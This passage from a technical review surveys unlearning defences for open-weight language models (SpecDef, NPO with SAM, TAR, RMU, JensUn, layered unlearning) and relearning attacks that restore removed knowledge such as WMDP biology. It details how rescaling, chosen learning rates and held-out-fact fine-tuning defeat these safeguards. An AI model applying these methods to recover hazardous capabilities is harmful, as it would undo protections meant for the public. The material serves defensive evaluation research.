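- The network is feed-forward, with weight matrices and fixed activation functions in alternation.
- The activation functions do not stretch distances by much, and neither do their first two derivatives, where these exist.
- The inputs have bounded length.

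Under these conditions, the data and the activation functions can add only a limited amount of curvature, so a developer who wants arbitrarily high curvature has to increase the singular values of the weight matrices. A second theorem shows that this increase can be reversed by using more linear layers. If the network has n layers and M is the largest singular value in any of them, there is a network that has the same outputs, at most (k − 1)n additional linear layers, and a largest singular value equal to the k-th root of M. For example, if M = 1,000,000 and k = 3, the largest singular value falls to 100 and the network has at most three times as many layers.

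The attacker's work therefore grows in proportion to k, while the developer's multiplier has to grow exponentially to keep up. If training works once every singular value is below 10, then M = 10⁶ requires k = 6 and M = 10¹² requires k = 12, so squaring the multiplier only doubles the work of undoing it. In an experiment on a model with 360 million weights and SpecDef in every layer, restoring normal training took about four times as many weights for a multiplier of 100,000 and ten times as many for 10 million. At the higher multiplier, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such defences can prevent accidents and deter attackers with few resources, but would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons.

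The theorems cover only some of the methods that slow training, although the paper's title promises limits on convergence-rate control and its text sometimes implies that they cover all of them. The main proof deals with feed-forward networks. For the attention and normalisation layers of language models, the paper argues briefly that the same limits should hold, but allows that some exotic architecture might escape them. More importantly, the theorems concern defences that raise the largest curvature. In the paper's tests, models with several earlier defences, including NPO with SAM, had about the same singular values as the undefended model. These defences seem to slow training by making the loss flat in the directions that matter for the attack, and the paper says explicitly that its framework does not rule them out as a class.

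This kind of flatness is still vulnerable to reparameterisation. A model trained with NPO and SAM had not reached 60% accuracy after 510 steps of an attack. After a mild function-preserving rescaling, the same attack brought it to 60% in about 70 steps on average. None of the ten earlier defences in the paper's wider comparison withstood ordinary fine-tuning across the range of learning rates.

### Training order and a surviving sign

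Ordinary training can produce resistance without removal, even with no deliberate defence. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, shows this with a model that outputs its single weight θ whatever the input. One training example, the target, has a label Y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. All the others are safe examples with label 0. The loss on an example with label y is ½(θ − y)².

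Start at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The target example moves the weight to 0.1Y, and every safe example after it multiplies the weight by 0.9. If the target comes first and 99 safe examples follow, the final weight is

0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹ × Y ≈ 0.000003Y

The output is practically the same as that of a model that never saw the target. But the weight is positive if Y was +1 and negative if Y was −1, so its sign reveals the label with certainty. The mutual information between weight and label is one bit, the same as if the target had come last and left the weight at 0.1Y.

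An attacker then fine-tunes on the target, again with step size 0.1, until the loss is at most 0.01. By the paper's formula, this takes 19 steps if the target came first in training and 18 if it came last, so order makes little difference with these numbers. A model that never saw the target also takes 19 steps, even though its weight is exactly zero and it contains no information about the label. Recovery time therefore cannot distinguish this model from the one trained on the target first, which kept the whole bit of information about the label.

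The example assumes the weight is stored exactly. Rosati and colleagues note that rounding or added noise would change the calculation. The usual floating-point formats preserve the sign of a number this small, but a developer who compressed the weights coarsely might round it to zero.

They also tested the effect of training order in Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. They trained the model on a long run of ordinary text, with a fixed block of news-classification examples placed at different points, then measured how quickly fine-tuning restored the skill. Recovery time tended to be shorter the later the block came, and it dropped sharply near the end of the run. They did not measure mutual information here, so the experiment shows only that the order of training affects recovery time.

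### Zero information and recovery in one step

An even simpler example shows removal without resistance. Let x be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the right label be x. The model outputs ax, and the developer releases it with a = 0, so every output is zero and carries no information about the label. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1. One gradient step of size 1, the fewest steps possible for any attack that needs training, takes a to 1 and the loss to zero.

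Whether this counts as removal depends on the measure of information, and Rosati and colleagues use different measures from the one Deeb and Roger proposed.

- Weight–data information is what the released weights reveal about the particular harmful dataset that the developer might have used. It is zero if the developer leaves that dataset out and nothing else in the training depends on it. The safe data may still contain enough to learn the same task.
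- Label–representation information is what one internal representation of a question, in a single fixed model, reveals about the right label. It is zero if the representation is the same for every question.
- Deeb and Roger's measure is what the released weights reveal about the answer to one fixed question, such as the founding year of the World Health Organization.

Label–representation information can be zero in a model whose weights still hold the knowledge. The paper includes a construction in which the developer replaces the final layer's output with a constant. That representation carries no information about any label, but the earlier layers are unchanged from pretraining and keep whatever facts they contained. The final layer is also as trainable as before, because its output still responds in the same way to small changes in its own weights. Such a model satisfies one of the three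 measures but may badly fail the definition of removal based on the released weights.

The model ax does not have this weakness. Its only weight is zero, so the information cannot be stored elsewhere in the model. Rosati and colleagues show that it satisfies both of their measures, even when a separate block of weights, trained only on safe data, makes the model useful for something else. A small change, which is not in their paper, makes it satisfy Deeb and Roger's condition too. Suppose the right label is x in one possible world and −x in the other. The developer releases a = 0 in both, so nobody can tell from the weights which world is the real one. The attacker can tell from the first labelled example, and one gradient step is still enough.

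In this example, the input already contains the answer and the model only has to copy it. A critic could fairly call that rigged, but useful language models are in a similar position. Someone who removes virology from a model normally wants to keep molecular biology, chemistry and the ability to follow a technical argument. These prepare the model well for learning virology from a textbook, even if the virology itself has been thoroughly removed. Conversely, *DETER* (2026) offers some evidence that resistance can increase when there is little knowledge left to remove. It reports that actively suppressing a subject during pretraining made the subject harder to acquire by fine-tuning than filtering its texts out of the training data did, as measured by the number of tokens of medical text needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such text.

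Removal does not imply fast relearning either. In the model abx, the settings (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0) both give an output of zero and carry no information about the label. One gradient step of size 1 takes the first to (1, 1), where its output is always correct. At (0, 0), the slope with respect to each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both slopes are zero and plain gradient descent never moves. An attacker can start it moving by slightly changing one weight by hand. Both settings would equally satisfy an unlearning objective that pushed the outputs to zero.

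Rosati and colleagues built a larger version on top of Pythia-160M. They froze the language model and trained a classifier on top of it to sort news articles into four categories. Then they set one of the classifier's matrices to zero, which made its internal representation constant, and multiplied the preceding matrix by a scale s. The released model's outputs were identical at every scale. Retraining the zeroed matrix brought accuracy to 70% in a single step at s = 1, in 31 steps at s = 0.0625 and in 306 steps at s = 0.02. At s = 0.015 or below, accuracy did not reach 70% within 500 steps.

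The slow cases are slow only because the attacker keeps the same learning rate. Shrinking the scale to s has exactly the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by s². At s = 0.02, an attacker who raised the rate from 0.1 to 250 would reproduce the fast run step by step. Most practitioners would consider that rate absurd, and a tester who searched only the usual range would report that the model is resistant.

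### Certificates based on information alone

Certifying resistance from removal would require a rule of the form "a model with this little information takes at least this many steps to recover". To examine such rules, Rosati and colleagues define the recovery time τ as the first step at which the attacker's expected loss falls to a chosen threshold ε. A certificate is a number B, calculated from some property of the released model, that is at most τ for every model in a stated class.

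If B depends only on mutual information, it must be the same for all models with equal information, which includes every function-preserving rescaling of a given model. It therefore has to hold for the fastest of them:

B ≤ the smallest recovery time among all equivalent versions of the model

For the two-weight model in the table, the recovery times included 24, 6 and 1 steps, so a certificate based on information could guarantee at most one step. The same is true of the model ax at zero information. Any attack that does not begin with success takes at least one step, so the certificate would be true but useless. This holds even if the attacker does not know how to rescale a model, because the developer could have released any of the equivalent versions.

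Rescaling changes the speed because it acts like a separate learning rate for each group of weights. Multiplying a by α and dividing b by α makes gradient descent follow the path it would have taken on the original weights with the learning rate for a divided by α² and the rate for b multiplied by α². With α = 10, the effective learning rate is a hundred times smaller for a and a hundred times larger for b. This holds exactly for plain gradient descent, but other optimisers need their own analysis. The effect disappears if the attacker freezes the rescaled weights.

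Attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another, allows the same kind of rescaling. In one test, Rosati and colleagues trained a 14-million-weight Pythia model to memorise 128 random pairings of items and answers, which were newly invented, so the pretrained weights could not have contained them. Six rescaled versions with identical outputs took between 865 and 1,825 steps to learn these pairings from the same batches.

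A second test used a small BERT text classifier that had unlearned two categories of news. Recovering them took 280 steps in the original classifier and 25 in a rescaled version. The exact ratio means little because this was a single paired run, but the amount of information in the outputs or internal representations cannot explain the difference, since both were the same in the two versions. The paper applies the same argument to models whose developers had filtered out biology texts before training.

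Unlearning may still help slow an attacker. As Rosati and colleagues say, it may well raise the starting loss or alter the gradients in ways that help the defender. But their proof shows that we can't infer a minimum recovery time from the information measure alone.

### What independence does guarantee

The one-step example may seem to contradict the claim that if the weights carry no information about a fact, no way of reading them can do better than a coin toss. It does not, because a fine-tuning attack combines the weights with data. Let Y be the fact, W the released weights, and A everything that the attacker brings: training examples, search results and prior knowledge. Whatever the attacker obtains in the end, O, depends only on W, A and perhaps some random numbers unrelated to the fact. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

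I(Y; O) ≤ I(Y; W, A)

Processing cannot create information about Y that the weights W and the attacker's data A did not jointly contain. If W and A are jointly independent of Y, they contain no information about it, so the attacker can only guess Y, regardless of the number of fine-tuning steps, the optimiser or the reparameterisation.

The word "jointly" matters because recovering a fact may require both the weights and the attacker's data. Suppose unlearning has removed the founding years of the United Nations and the World Health Organization, but the weights still encode that the second came three years after the first. The interval alone gives neither year, but an attacker whose data include the United Nations' founding year, 1945, can work out that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Deeb and Roger describe unlearning as successful when neither the weights alone nor the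 attacker's known facts alone are enough to recover the other facts. Their test is stricter than this wording because it combines the two, so it could expose a leak that needs both.

When the attacker's data contain the answer, as in the one-step example where the attacker trains on correct labels, the right-hand side of the inequality is positive and the guarantee no longer holds. The inequality also does not include the number of training steps, so it cannot show that learning from those labels takes long. Removal does ensure that the attacker has to supply the missing information. If a model no longer contains the answers to 1,000 unguessable yes-or-no questions, an attacker needs at least 1,000 bits of data to make it answer them all correctly, but that is only 125 bytes and will not deter anyone who already has the answers.

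How much protection removal gives depends on whether the attacker can get the knowledge elsewhere. If a hospital record was in the training data, removing it from the weights protects the patient completely, provided the attacker has no other source for the record and cannot infer it from other information. Much hazardous biology is in published papers, and an attacker can fine-tune the model on them. Removal then protects only what the attacker can neither find in the papers nor work out from them. How long the model takes to learn the rest depends on the related knowledge it has kept, how its weights represent that knowledge, and the attacker's choice of optimiser and learning rate.

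## Relearning tests of the defences

Researchers can only find out how long a defence lasts in a real language model by attacking it and measuring how much of the knowledge returns. The results vary a good deal with the attack, so a defence that looks strong in one test can fail quickly in another.

### Small doses of the forget set

Fan and colleagues tested SAM against the attack that had undone plain NPO on Zephyr-7B-beta. The attack fine-tunes the unlearned model on a few examples from the forget set. They scored each model by its unlearning effectiveness, which is one minus its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, so guessing gives about 0.75. They averaged the scores over five random draws of the fine-tuning examples.

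| Relearning data | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 20 examples, one pass | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 40 examples, one pass | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 60 examples, one pass | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 20 examples, two passes | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 20 examples, three passes | 0.37 | 0.59 |

According to Fan and colleagues, the heavier attacks bring plain NPO almost back to the original model's score, which would put that score at about 0.37 or slightly lower. If it was 0.37, the lightest attack undid 46% of the forgetting with plain NPO but only 11% with SAM. Even with SAM, however, an attack with 60 examples undid 78% of the forgetting, and the model answered 55% of the questions correctly.

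One pass over 60 examples and three passes over 20 both show the model 60 examples in total. Plain NPO scored 0.37 either way, but NPO with SAM scored 0.45 after the 60 different examples and 0.59 after the repeated ones. These scores fit either of two explanations, since the extra examples may have taught the model more biology or may have directed the weight updates more accurately towards recovering biology it still knew.

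The four other ways of flattening the loss also beat plain NPO, but by less than SAM did. Weight averaging almost matched SAM after 20 examples, at 0.69, but had fallen to 0.40 after 60. SAM reduced general ability slightly, with 42% on MMLU against 44% for plain NPO. RMU kept 57%, but relearning undid its forgetting sooner than that of NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only three layers, while the attacker can change all of them.

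Other attacks used 60 examples of unrelated text, taken from news articles, school maths problems or film reviews, and the SAM model again retained more of its unlearning than the plain NPO model. On the MUSE benchmark, SAM slowed the return of both word-for-word recall of passages and the ability to answer questions about them. Word-for-word recall changed more under attack.

### The same attack at five learning rates

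In the paper that introduced SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues compared earlier defences on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained until accuracy on the WMDP biology questions passed 60% or training reached 510 steps, whereas Fan and colleagues trained every model on a fixed amount of text. They ran the attack three times at each of five learning rates. The table gives the average number of steps and, for defences that lasted all 510 steps, the final accuracy.

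| Learning rate | Untreated model | RMU | NPO | NPO with SAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | over 510 (55.8%) | over 510 (50.6%) | over 510 (45.6%) | over 510 (30.7%) |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 40 | 66 | 73 | 126 |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 33 | 46 | 46 | 76 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 43 | 66 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 23 | 46 | 63 | 66 |

At a learning rate of 0.00001, adding SAM to NPO delayed relearning by only three steps on average. The true difference may be smaller, because all the averages are consistent with accuracy being checked every ten steps. If so, an average of 43 would mean that two runs reached the threshold at step 40 and one at step 50. TAR lasted longer, at 66 steps, but that much fine-tuning is still a very small obstacle.

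At the lowest learning rate, by contrast, all four defences appear to work very well. TAR started at 29.0% and gained less than two percentage points in 510 steps, so a tester who tried only this rate could have reported that the model was practically impossible to retrain.

The learning rates explain much of this result. Rosati and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. If every step went in the same direction, 510 steps at 0.000001 would move a weight by about 0.0005, while 40 steps at 0.00001 would move it by 0.0004. The first attack therefore has almost 13 times as many steps but can move the weights only slightly further. Distance is not the full explanation, since NPO had still not reached 60% after the 510 slow steps. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn at all below a learning rate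 of 0.000001, so the attack may have been close to the point where training stops working.

The highest learning rate did not always give the attacker the fastest recovery. NPO with SAM took 63 steps at 0.00003 and 43 at 0.00001. A tester who used only 0.00003 would have found that recovery took 17 steps longer with SAM than with plain NPO, although the NPO runs differed by more than that. Since an attacker can choose the rate, the fairest single figure for each defence is its fastest recovery at any rate tested: 23 steps for RMU, 40 for NPO, 43 for NPO with SAM and 66 for TAR.

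Results also vary by chance between runs. Gradient difference, which includes no protection against relearning, took an average of 223 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005, with a standard deviation of 248. Given three runs and a limit of 510 steps, two runs probably passed 60% after about 80 steps and the third did not within the limit. The third run alone would have made plain gradient difference look more robust than TAR.

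These results do not contradict those of Fan and colleagues. A defence that slows only the first few steps of relearning does well when tested after a small, fixed amount of it, but poorly when the test measures how long the attacker takes to reach 60%, if the attacker soon catches up. In the one-pass attacks on Zephyr, SAM's lead over plain NPO shrank from 0.13 with 20 examples to 0.08 with 60. The two papers also used different models, and the details of the unlearning may have differed.

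The comparison shows that recovery need not take many more than 43 steps for this NPO model with SAM, however well the model did at the lowest rate. Recovery may be even easier for an attacker who adapts to the defence, since Rosati and colleagues report that the earlier defences were very easy to undo with optimisers that take curvature into account.

It is less clear that the number of steps measures recovery. Before the attack, the untreated Llama model answered only 48.2% of the questions correctly, so a model that passes 60% does better than the untreated model did. The fine-tuning must have taught it some new biology or helped it make better use of what it knew. An unlearned model that reaches 60% has probably both recovered removed knowledge and improved in one of these ways, and the number of steps does not show how much of each occurred.

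### JensUn

A model can resist relearning without having been trained against a simulated attacker. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents JensUn, which trains the model to answer questions from the forget set with "No idea" and to give the same outputs as the original model on the retain set. Its objective includes neither a weight change nor a fine-tuning attack. For both sets, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure, with a fixed maximum, of the difference between two probability distributions.

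Singh and colleagues chose this measure mainly because it changes the model gently at first. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal. With the ordinary training loss, −log q, the total size of the gradient on the model's output scores is

2(1 − q)

while with the Jensen–Shannon divergence it is

q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q)

Before unlearning, the model almost never answers "No idea", so q is very small. If q is 0.001, the first expression is about 2 and the second about 0.007. The ordinary loss therefore makes large changes at the start, before anything pulls the model back towards its original behaviour on the retain set. JensUn starts slowly, and the forget and retain terms then stay roughly in balance. This explains why the model remains useful, but it doesn't imply that relearning will be slow, for which the evidence is experimental.

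The researchers wrote 100 questions about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and unlearned the answers from a Llama model with three billion weights. They asked each question in many different wordings, with and without other solved questions before it, and counted a fact as remembered if the model got any version right. By this strict measure, the model remembered 76% of the facts before unlearning.

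They then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 600 steps, either on 200 general-knowledge questions or on the 400 questions of the retain set, which cover related events such as other space missions and other eruptions. Neither set contains the forgotten facts. Gradient difference had cut the share of remembered facts to 2%, but fine-tuning raised it to 51% with the general questions and 53% with the related ones. For JensUn, the share rose from 0% to 3% and 23%, respectively. When they doubled the unlearning to 400 steps, the share for JensUn rose only from 1% to 3% with either set, and the model still answered ordinary requests about as well as the original.

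Singh and colleagues tried NPO with SAM on the same questions. After 400 steps of unlearning, the model remembered 15% of the facts, and relearning raised this to 58%. On its own, this is weak evidence against SAM, because the unlearning had badly damaged the model. Its answers to ordinary requests were nearly always worse than the original model's. Singh and colleagues also made only a small search for good settings, and say they could not make the method work on this dataset.

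RMU did much better here than against Rosati and colleagues' attack. With 400 steps of unlearning, the share of facts the model remembered rose from 11% to 14% after the general questions and to 23% after the related ones. In the Llama comparison, RMU was the first of the four defences in the table to fail at every rate where they failed. The two tests used different models and subjects, and the attacker's text covered the unlearned subject in the Llama comparison but avoided it here, a difference that can affect how defences rank.

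Singh and colleagues also gave the attacker the forget questions for two of the five events. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on these, the model correctly answered 3 of the 60 questions about the other three events, and after 1,000 steps it correctly answered 9. Storing the weights with fewer digits brought back no forgotten knowledge here, although it had done so in models unlearned by other methods.

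The paper's subtitle calls this forgetting "almost irreversible", which is a stronger claim than its attacks can support. For their two main attacks, Singh and colleagues searched over the number of steps but report only one learning rate, 0.00001. That rate was close to the best for the attacker against several defences on Llama-3.1-8B, but it is unclear whether it is the best against JensUn, and TAR also looked almost irreversible at one learning rate.

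### Relearning from text without the answers

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used relearning text without the answers to the test questions, to make sure the model had not learned those answers from the attacker's data. They call this benign relearning because the text can be harmless.

For WMDP, they had GPT write paragraphs of general background from public articles, and checked that none directly answered a test question. They removed the answer options from 70 questions and had GPT-4 score the models' written answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr scored 5.92 before unlearning. NPO reduced this to 1, and fine-tuning on the background text brought it back to 5.08. They had applied NPO by training only a small add-on to the weights, and found that unlearning done this way was easier to undo. But fine-tuning also raised the score from 1.27 to 6.2 for a model unlearned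 by gradient ascent on all its weights.

The scores probably overstate how much hazardous knowledge returned, because they measure how relevant an answer is to the question. The unlearned models often produced near-gibberish, and training on any well-written text about biology would make their answers more relevant. The results also depended on the form of the test. After RMU, relearning easily restored correct multiple-choice answers, but Hu and colleagues could not get the model to complete sentences about the same material.

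Their work with the Harry Potter books avoids part of this problem. They trained a model to memorise an excerpt, unlearned the excerpt, and then fine-tuned the model on general facts about the main characters. The model again reproduced parts of the original wording, which the general facts did not contain. In another test, they removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the relearning text. After light unlearning, the model still produced her name in more than 70% of cases, though longer unlearning made the name harder to recover.

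Hu and colleagues suggest that relearning works because most forget losses lower the probability of each token given the ones before it without breaking the associations between tokens. To demonstrate this, they had a model memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark". They then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, and fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model produced "Anthony Mark" in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once.

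*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) challenges the conclusion, which researchers drew from results like these, that the danger lies in text on the same topic as the forgotten material. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues, sorts relearning texts by how close they are to the topic and reports that closer texts restore more. But BLUR trains for one pass over each set of text, and the sets differ in size, so larger sets get more training steps. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result along the way, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

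They propose that the wording of a relearning set matters more than its topic, and tested this on TOFU's invented authors. They unlearned ten authors and then asked for their full names, in questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City…?" One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second contained similar full-name questions about authors the model had not unlearned. The second set restored more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods they tried. When they unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored none of the names even after long relearning, while the second restored names within a few steps.

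They attribute this to the form of the answers. Each one begins with a stock phrase, "The full name of the author is", and ends with the name. Because the phrase recurs in many answers and the name does not, unlearning lowers the probability of the phrase more than that of the name. The model stops giving the name mainly because it no longer produces the phrase that leads to it. Training on similarly worded questions restores the phrase, and the model then gives the name. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that on the unlearned model the similarly worded questions produced gradients much closer to those of the forgotten questions than the on-topic ones did.

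The TOFU experiment is stronger evidence for this than their re-analysis of BLUR. They score similarity of wording by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, with 1 meaning identical text. On TOFU, the similarly worded questions score 0.45 and the on-topic ones score 0.23. For the Harry Potter material, all three sets score between 0.18 and 0.19. These nearly equal scores are consistent with the equal recovery, but the measure barely separates filler Latin from a description of Harry Potter, so it cannot explain much about why either leads to recovery.

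The explanation also suggests rewording the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the training has to act on the names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, the attack that had previously restored names recovered none. The model also forgot in fewer steps and lost less of its other knowledge.

Rewording is not always enough. Singh and colleagues had trained all their models on five wordings of each forget question, and gradient difference still rose from 2% to 51%. Their retain set was also a fairly demanding test by this account, because they had asked for its questions to be similar in style to the forgotten ones. That may be one reason the retain set restored more than the general-knowledge questions did for most of the methods.

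The similarly worded questions never mention the ten authors whose names came back. Nobody could guess an invented name in full, so the weights must still have contained them. Training the same unlearned model on the on-topic questions restored nothing, even though those questions included the names. If Yoon and colleagues had run only that attack, they might easily have concluded that the model had lost the names.

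## Experiments that tell hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

Deeb and Roger apply the same reasoning as for the recovered TOFU names in a general test. They take a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, make the model unlearn them all, fine-tune it on most of them and then ask it about the rest. The fine-tuning can't have taught the model the held-out facts, so any that it recovers were only hidden.

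### The held-out-fact test

Deeb and Roger call their attack retraining on T (RTT), where T is the set of facts the attacker trains on and V is the set held out. The result of interest is whether the model recovers V. If unlearning has mainly trained the model not to answer questions of a certain kind, training on T can undo that, and the model then recovers the facts in V as well. Because T and V are independent, the attack can run much longer than an ordinary relearning test, in which long training might teach the model the answers.

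They ran the test on four sets of facts:

- Years contains major events of the 20th century and their dates. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 does not help anyone choose between 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 for the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain.
- MMLU covers dozens of subjects, which they sorted into ten groups with little in common. They unlearned five groups and used the other five as the retain set.
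- WMDP-Deduped contains 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They removed questions that test a skill, and any that resembled another question too closely.
- Random Birthdays gives random birth years to people with randomly generated names. No model could know these, so they first taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

In each case the attacker trained on 628 items (T) and was tested on another 157 (V). Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but ran the attack and the test with four-choice questions. They mainly used a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights and compared gradient difference, RMU and training on all the wrong answers to each question. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by at most 5%. For the attack, they tried six learning rates and up to six passes over T, kept the best result, and averaged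 over two choices of V.

RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the facts they were meant to remove, while training on wrong answers had less effect. After the attack, accuracy on V was close to its original level for all three methods on Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped.

This result means little if the answers to V can be inferred from T. Deeb and Roger checked this by running the attack on a model that had never learned the random birthdays. The highest accuracy they got was 31.2%, which corresponds to 49 correct answers out of 157. Guessing would give about 39, and the best of many guessing runs could easily reach 49.

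A second control used knowledge that was certainly still in the model. The researchers taught the birthdays to the first half of the network's layers, reaching 98% accuracy, and then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. The model was also trained to keep the other birthdays, so it could not just stop answering questions about birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. RTT quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%, so the attack can recover facts that are hidden for some people but not others.

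Both controls used birthdays, so for the other three datasets the independence of the facts depends on how Deeb and Roger selected the questions. A model might learn from 628 WMDP questions how their writers tend to phrase right answers, and so do slightly better than chance on V without knowing any biology. But such a small gain would hardly explain a return to almost the original accuracy.

### What the recovery rate measures

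Deeb and Roger summarise each result as a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT) / (accuracy on V of the original model after RTT)

Both models undergo the attack, so practice with the question format can help either one. The recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% with every method that preserved the model's other abilities.

The recovery rate is a share of the original model's accuracy, not of its knowledge, so it stays above zero even when the knowledge is gone. Suppose the original model scores 65% on four-choice questions. A model that knows none of the facts would get 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 0.25/0.65, or 0.38. Subtracting 0.25 from both accuracies gives a ratio that is zero for pure guessing and one for complete recovery. In this example, a recovery rate of 0.88 corresponds to an accuracy of 57.2%. The corrected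 ratio is 0.322/0.40, or about 0.81, so most of the knowledge has come back, but a smaller share than the uncorrected 0.88.

The corrected ratio also makes datasets easier to compare, because the floor of the uncorrected ratio depends on the original model's accuracy. If the original model scored only 45%, complete removal would leave an uncorrected recovery rate of 0.56. Sampling error is a smaller problem, which Deeb and Roger estimate at no more than about 5.5 percentage points for an accuracy averaged over two runs.

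The need to preserve other abilities might have limited the unlearning. One experiment tested this by applying RMU to Years more and more strongly, until accuracy on the retained material had dropped to 25%. Accuracy on the dates targeted for unlearning was still high after RTT, so the model still contained them even after losing most of what it was supposed to keep.

High accuracy on V is strong evidence that the mutual information between the weights and the answers is well above zero. Low accuracy is much weaker evidence of removal, because another attack might succeed. For example, Deeb and Roger note that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T would uncover the facts in T but leave those in V hidden. They also tried RTT on a model protected by RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to the internal representations of harmful text to make fine-tuning harder.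 After a wide search over learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

### Facts that a model learned by fine-tuning

The results differed on Random Birthdays. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were both below 35%. If the model knew nearly all the birthdays before unlearning, guessing alone would give about 25%, so very little knowledge had returned with those two methods.

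Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make the changes easy to reverse. The model sees an invented birthday only in a short burst of training at the end, but it may have seen the date of a famous event in many documents and contexts. Gradient ascent on a few sentences might therefore undo most of what the model learned about the birthday and little of what it learned about the event. However, they fine-tuned on only one dataset and do not claim to have established the cause.

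The result was also sensitive to a small error in the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and RTT recovered the birthdays after unlearning. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, RTT no longer recovered most of the birthdays for two of the three unlearning methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

TOFU's invented authors also enter the model only through fine-tuning, so success on TOFU may overstate how well a method would remove knowledge learned in pretraining. Even fine-tuned facts don't always disappear, as shown by the names that Yoon, Hong and colleagues recovered.

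### Forgetting in layers

RTT works best when one mechanism hides all the facts. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to avoid relying on a single mechanism. It divides the forget set into parts, such as A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while training to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. In the first stage it must block A without blocking B, which should require a mechanism specific to A. An attacker who later retrains the model on B may disable whatever blocks B but leave the block on A in place.

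Qian and colleagues tested this on WMDP with Zephyr-7B-beta, using RMU for each stage. In the four-part version, the attacker fine-tunes on three parts and the test covers the fourth, which is similar to Deeb and Roger's split. They also replaced the attacker's multiple-choice questions with raw text on the same material. The table gives accuracy on the part the attacker did not have.

| Part tested | RMU, after questions | RMU, after raw text | Layered RMU, after questions | Layered RMU, after raw text |
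|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unlearned first | 47% | 55% | 31% | 51% |
| B | 48% | 49% | 39% | 48% |
| C | 44% | 48% | 42% | 51% |
| D, unlearned last | 46% | 52% | 49% | 56% |

A tester who used only the attack with questions would conclude that most of part A had gone, since 31% is not far above guessing. But training on raw text brought accuracy to 51%. This training might have taught the model some biology or cybersecurity, which a control could measure by giving the same text to a model known to lack the facts, such as a new model trained only to imitate an ignorant one. Teaching alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though, because it should also have helped the ordinary RMU model, which scored only eight points higher with raw text than with questions, compared with 20 for the layered model.

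Before the attack, the layered model correctly answered only 15% of the roughly 184 questions in part A. Guessing would give 25%, with a standard deviation of about three points. Chance rarely produces a score as low as 15%, so the model was probably avoiding right answers that it could still identify.

The protection depends on the order of unlearning. Part D gained none because it was unlearned last, when nothing was left in the forget set for the model to keep. Raw text is also not always the stronger attack. On Years, with three parts, an attacker who had B and C raised the layered model's accuracy on A to 43% with questions but only 32% with raw text. Qian and colleagues ran every attack at a learning rate of 0.000001, which they found sufficient to break the methods without layering. But at that rate, RMU, NPO, NPO with SAM and TAR all lasted 510 steps in the comparison by Rosati and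 colleagues. A higher rate might recover more from the layered models too.

Qian and colleagues also report a "recovery rate", but they define it as the accuracy the layered model regains divided by the accuracy the ordinary model regains. In the three-part version, the rate for A was 0.06 after the attacker trained on questions from C, so the layered model regained 6% as much accuracy as the ordinary one. Because the definitions differ, this rate can't be compared directly with Deeb and Roger's 0.88.

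### Restoring parts of the original network

Researchers can also examine the unlearned network directly, most simply by measuring how far unlearning has moved the weights. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) seek tamper resistance through weight-space regularisation, which adds a term to the training objective that acts on the weights themselves. Distance is useful to measure because, if the unlearned weights are close to the original ones, a short weight change restores the original model. A large distance proves much less, because a function-preserving change such as SpecDef can move the weights a long way without removing any facts.

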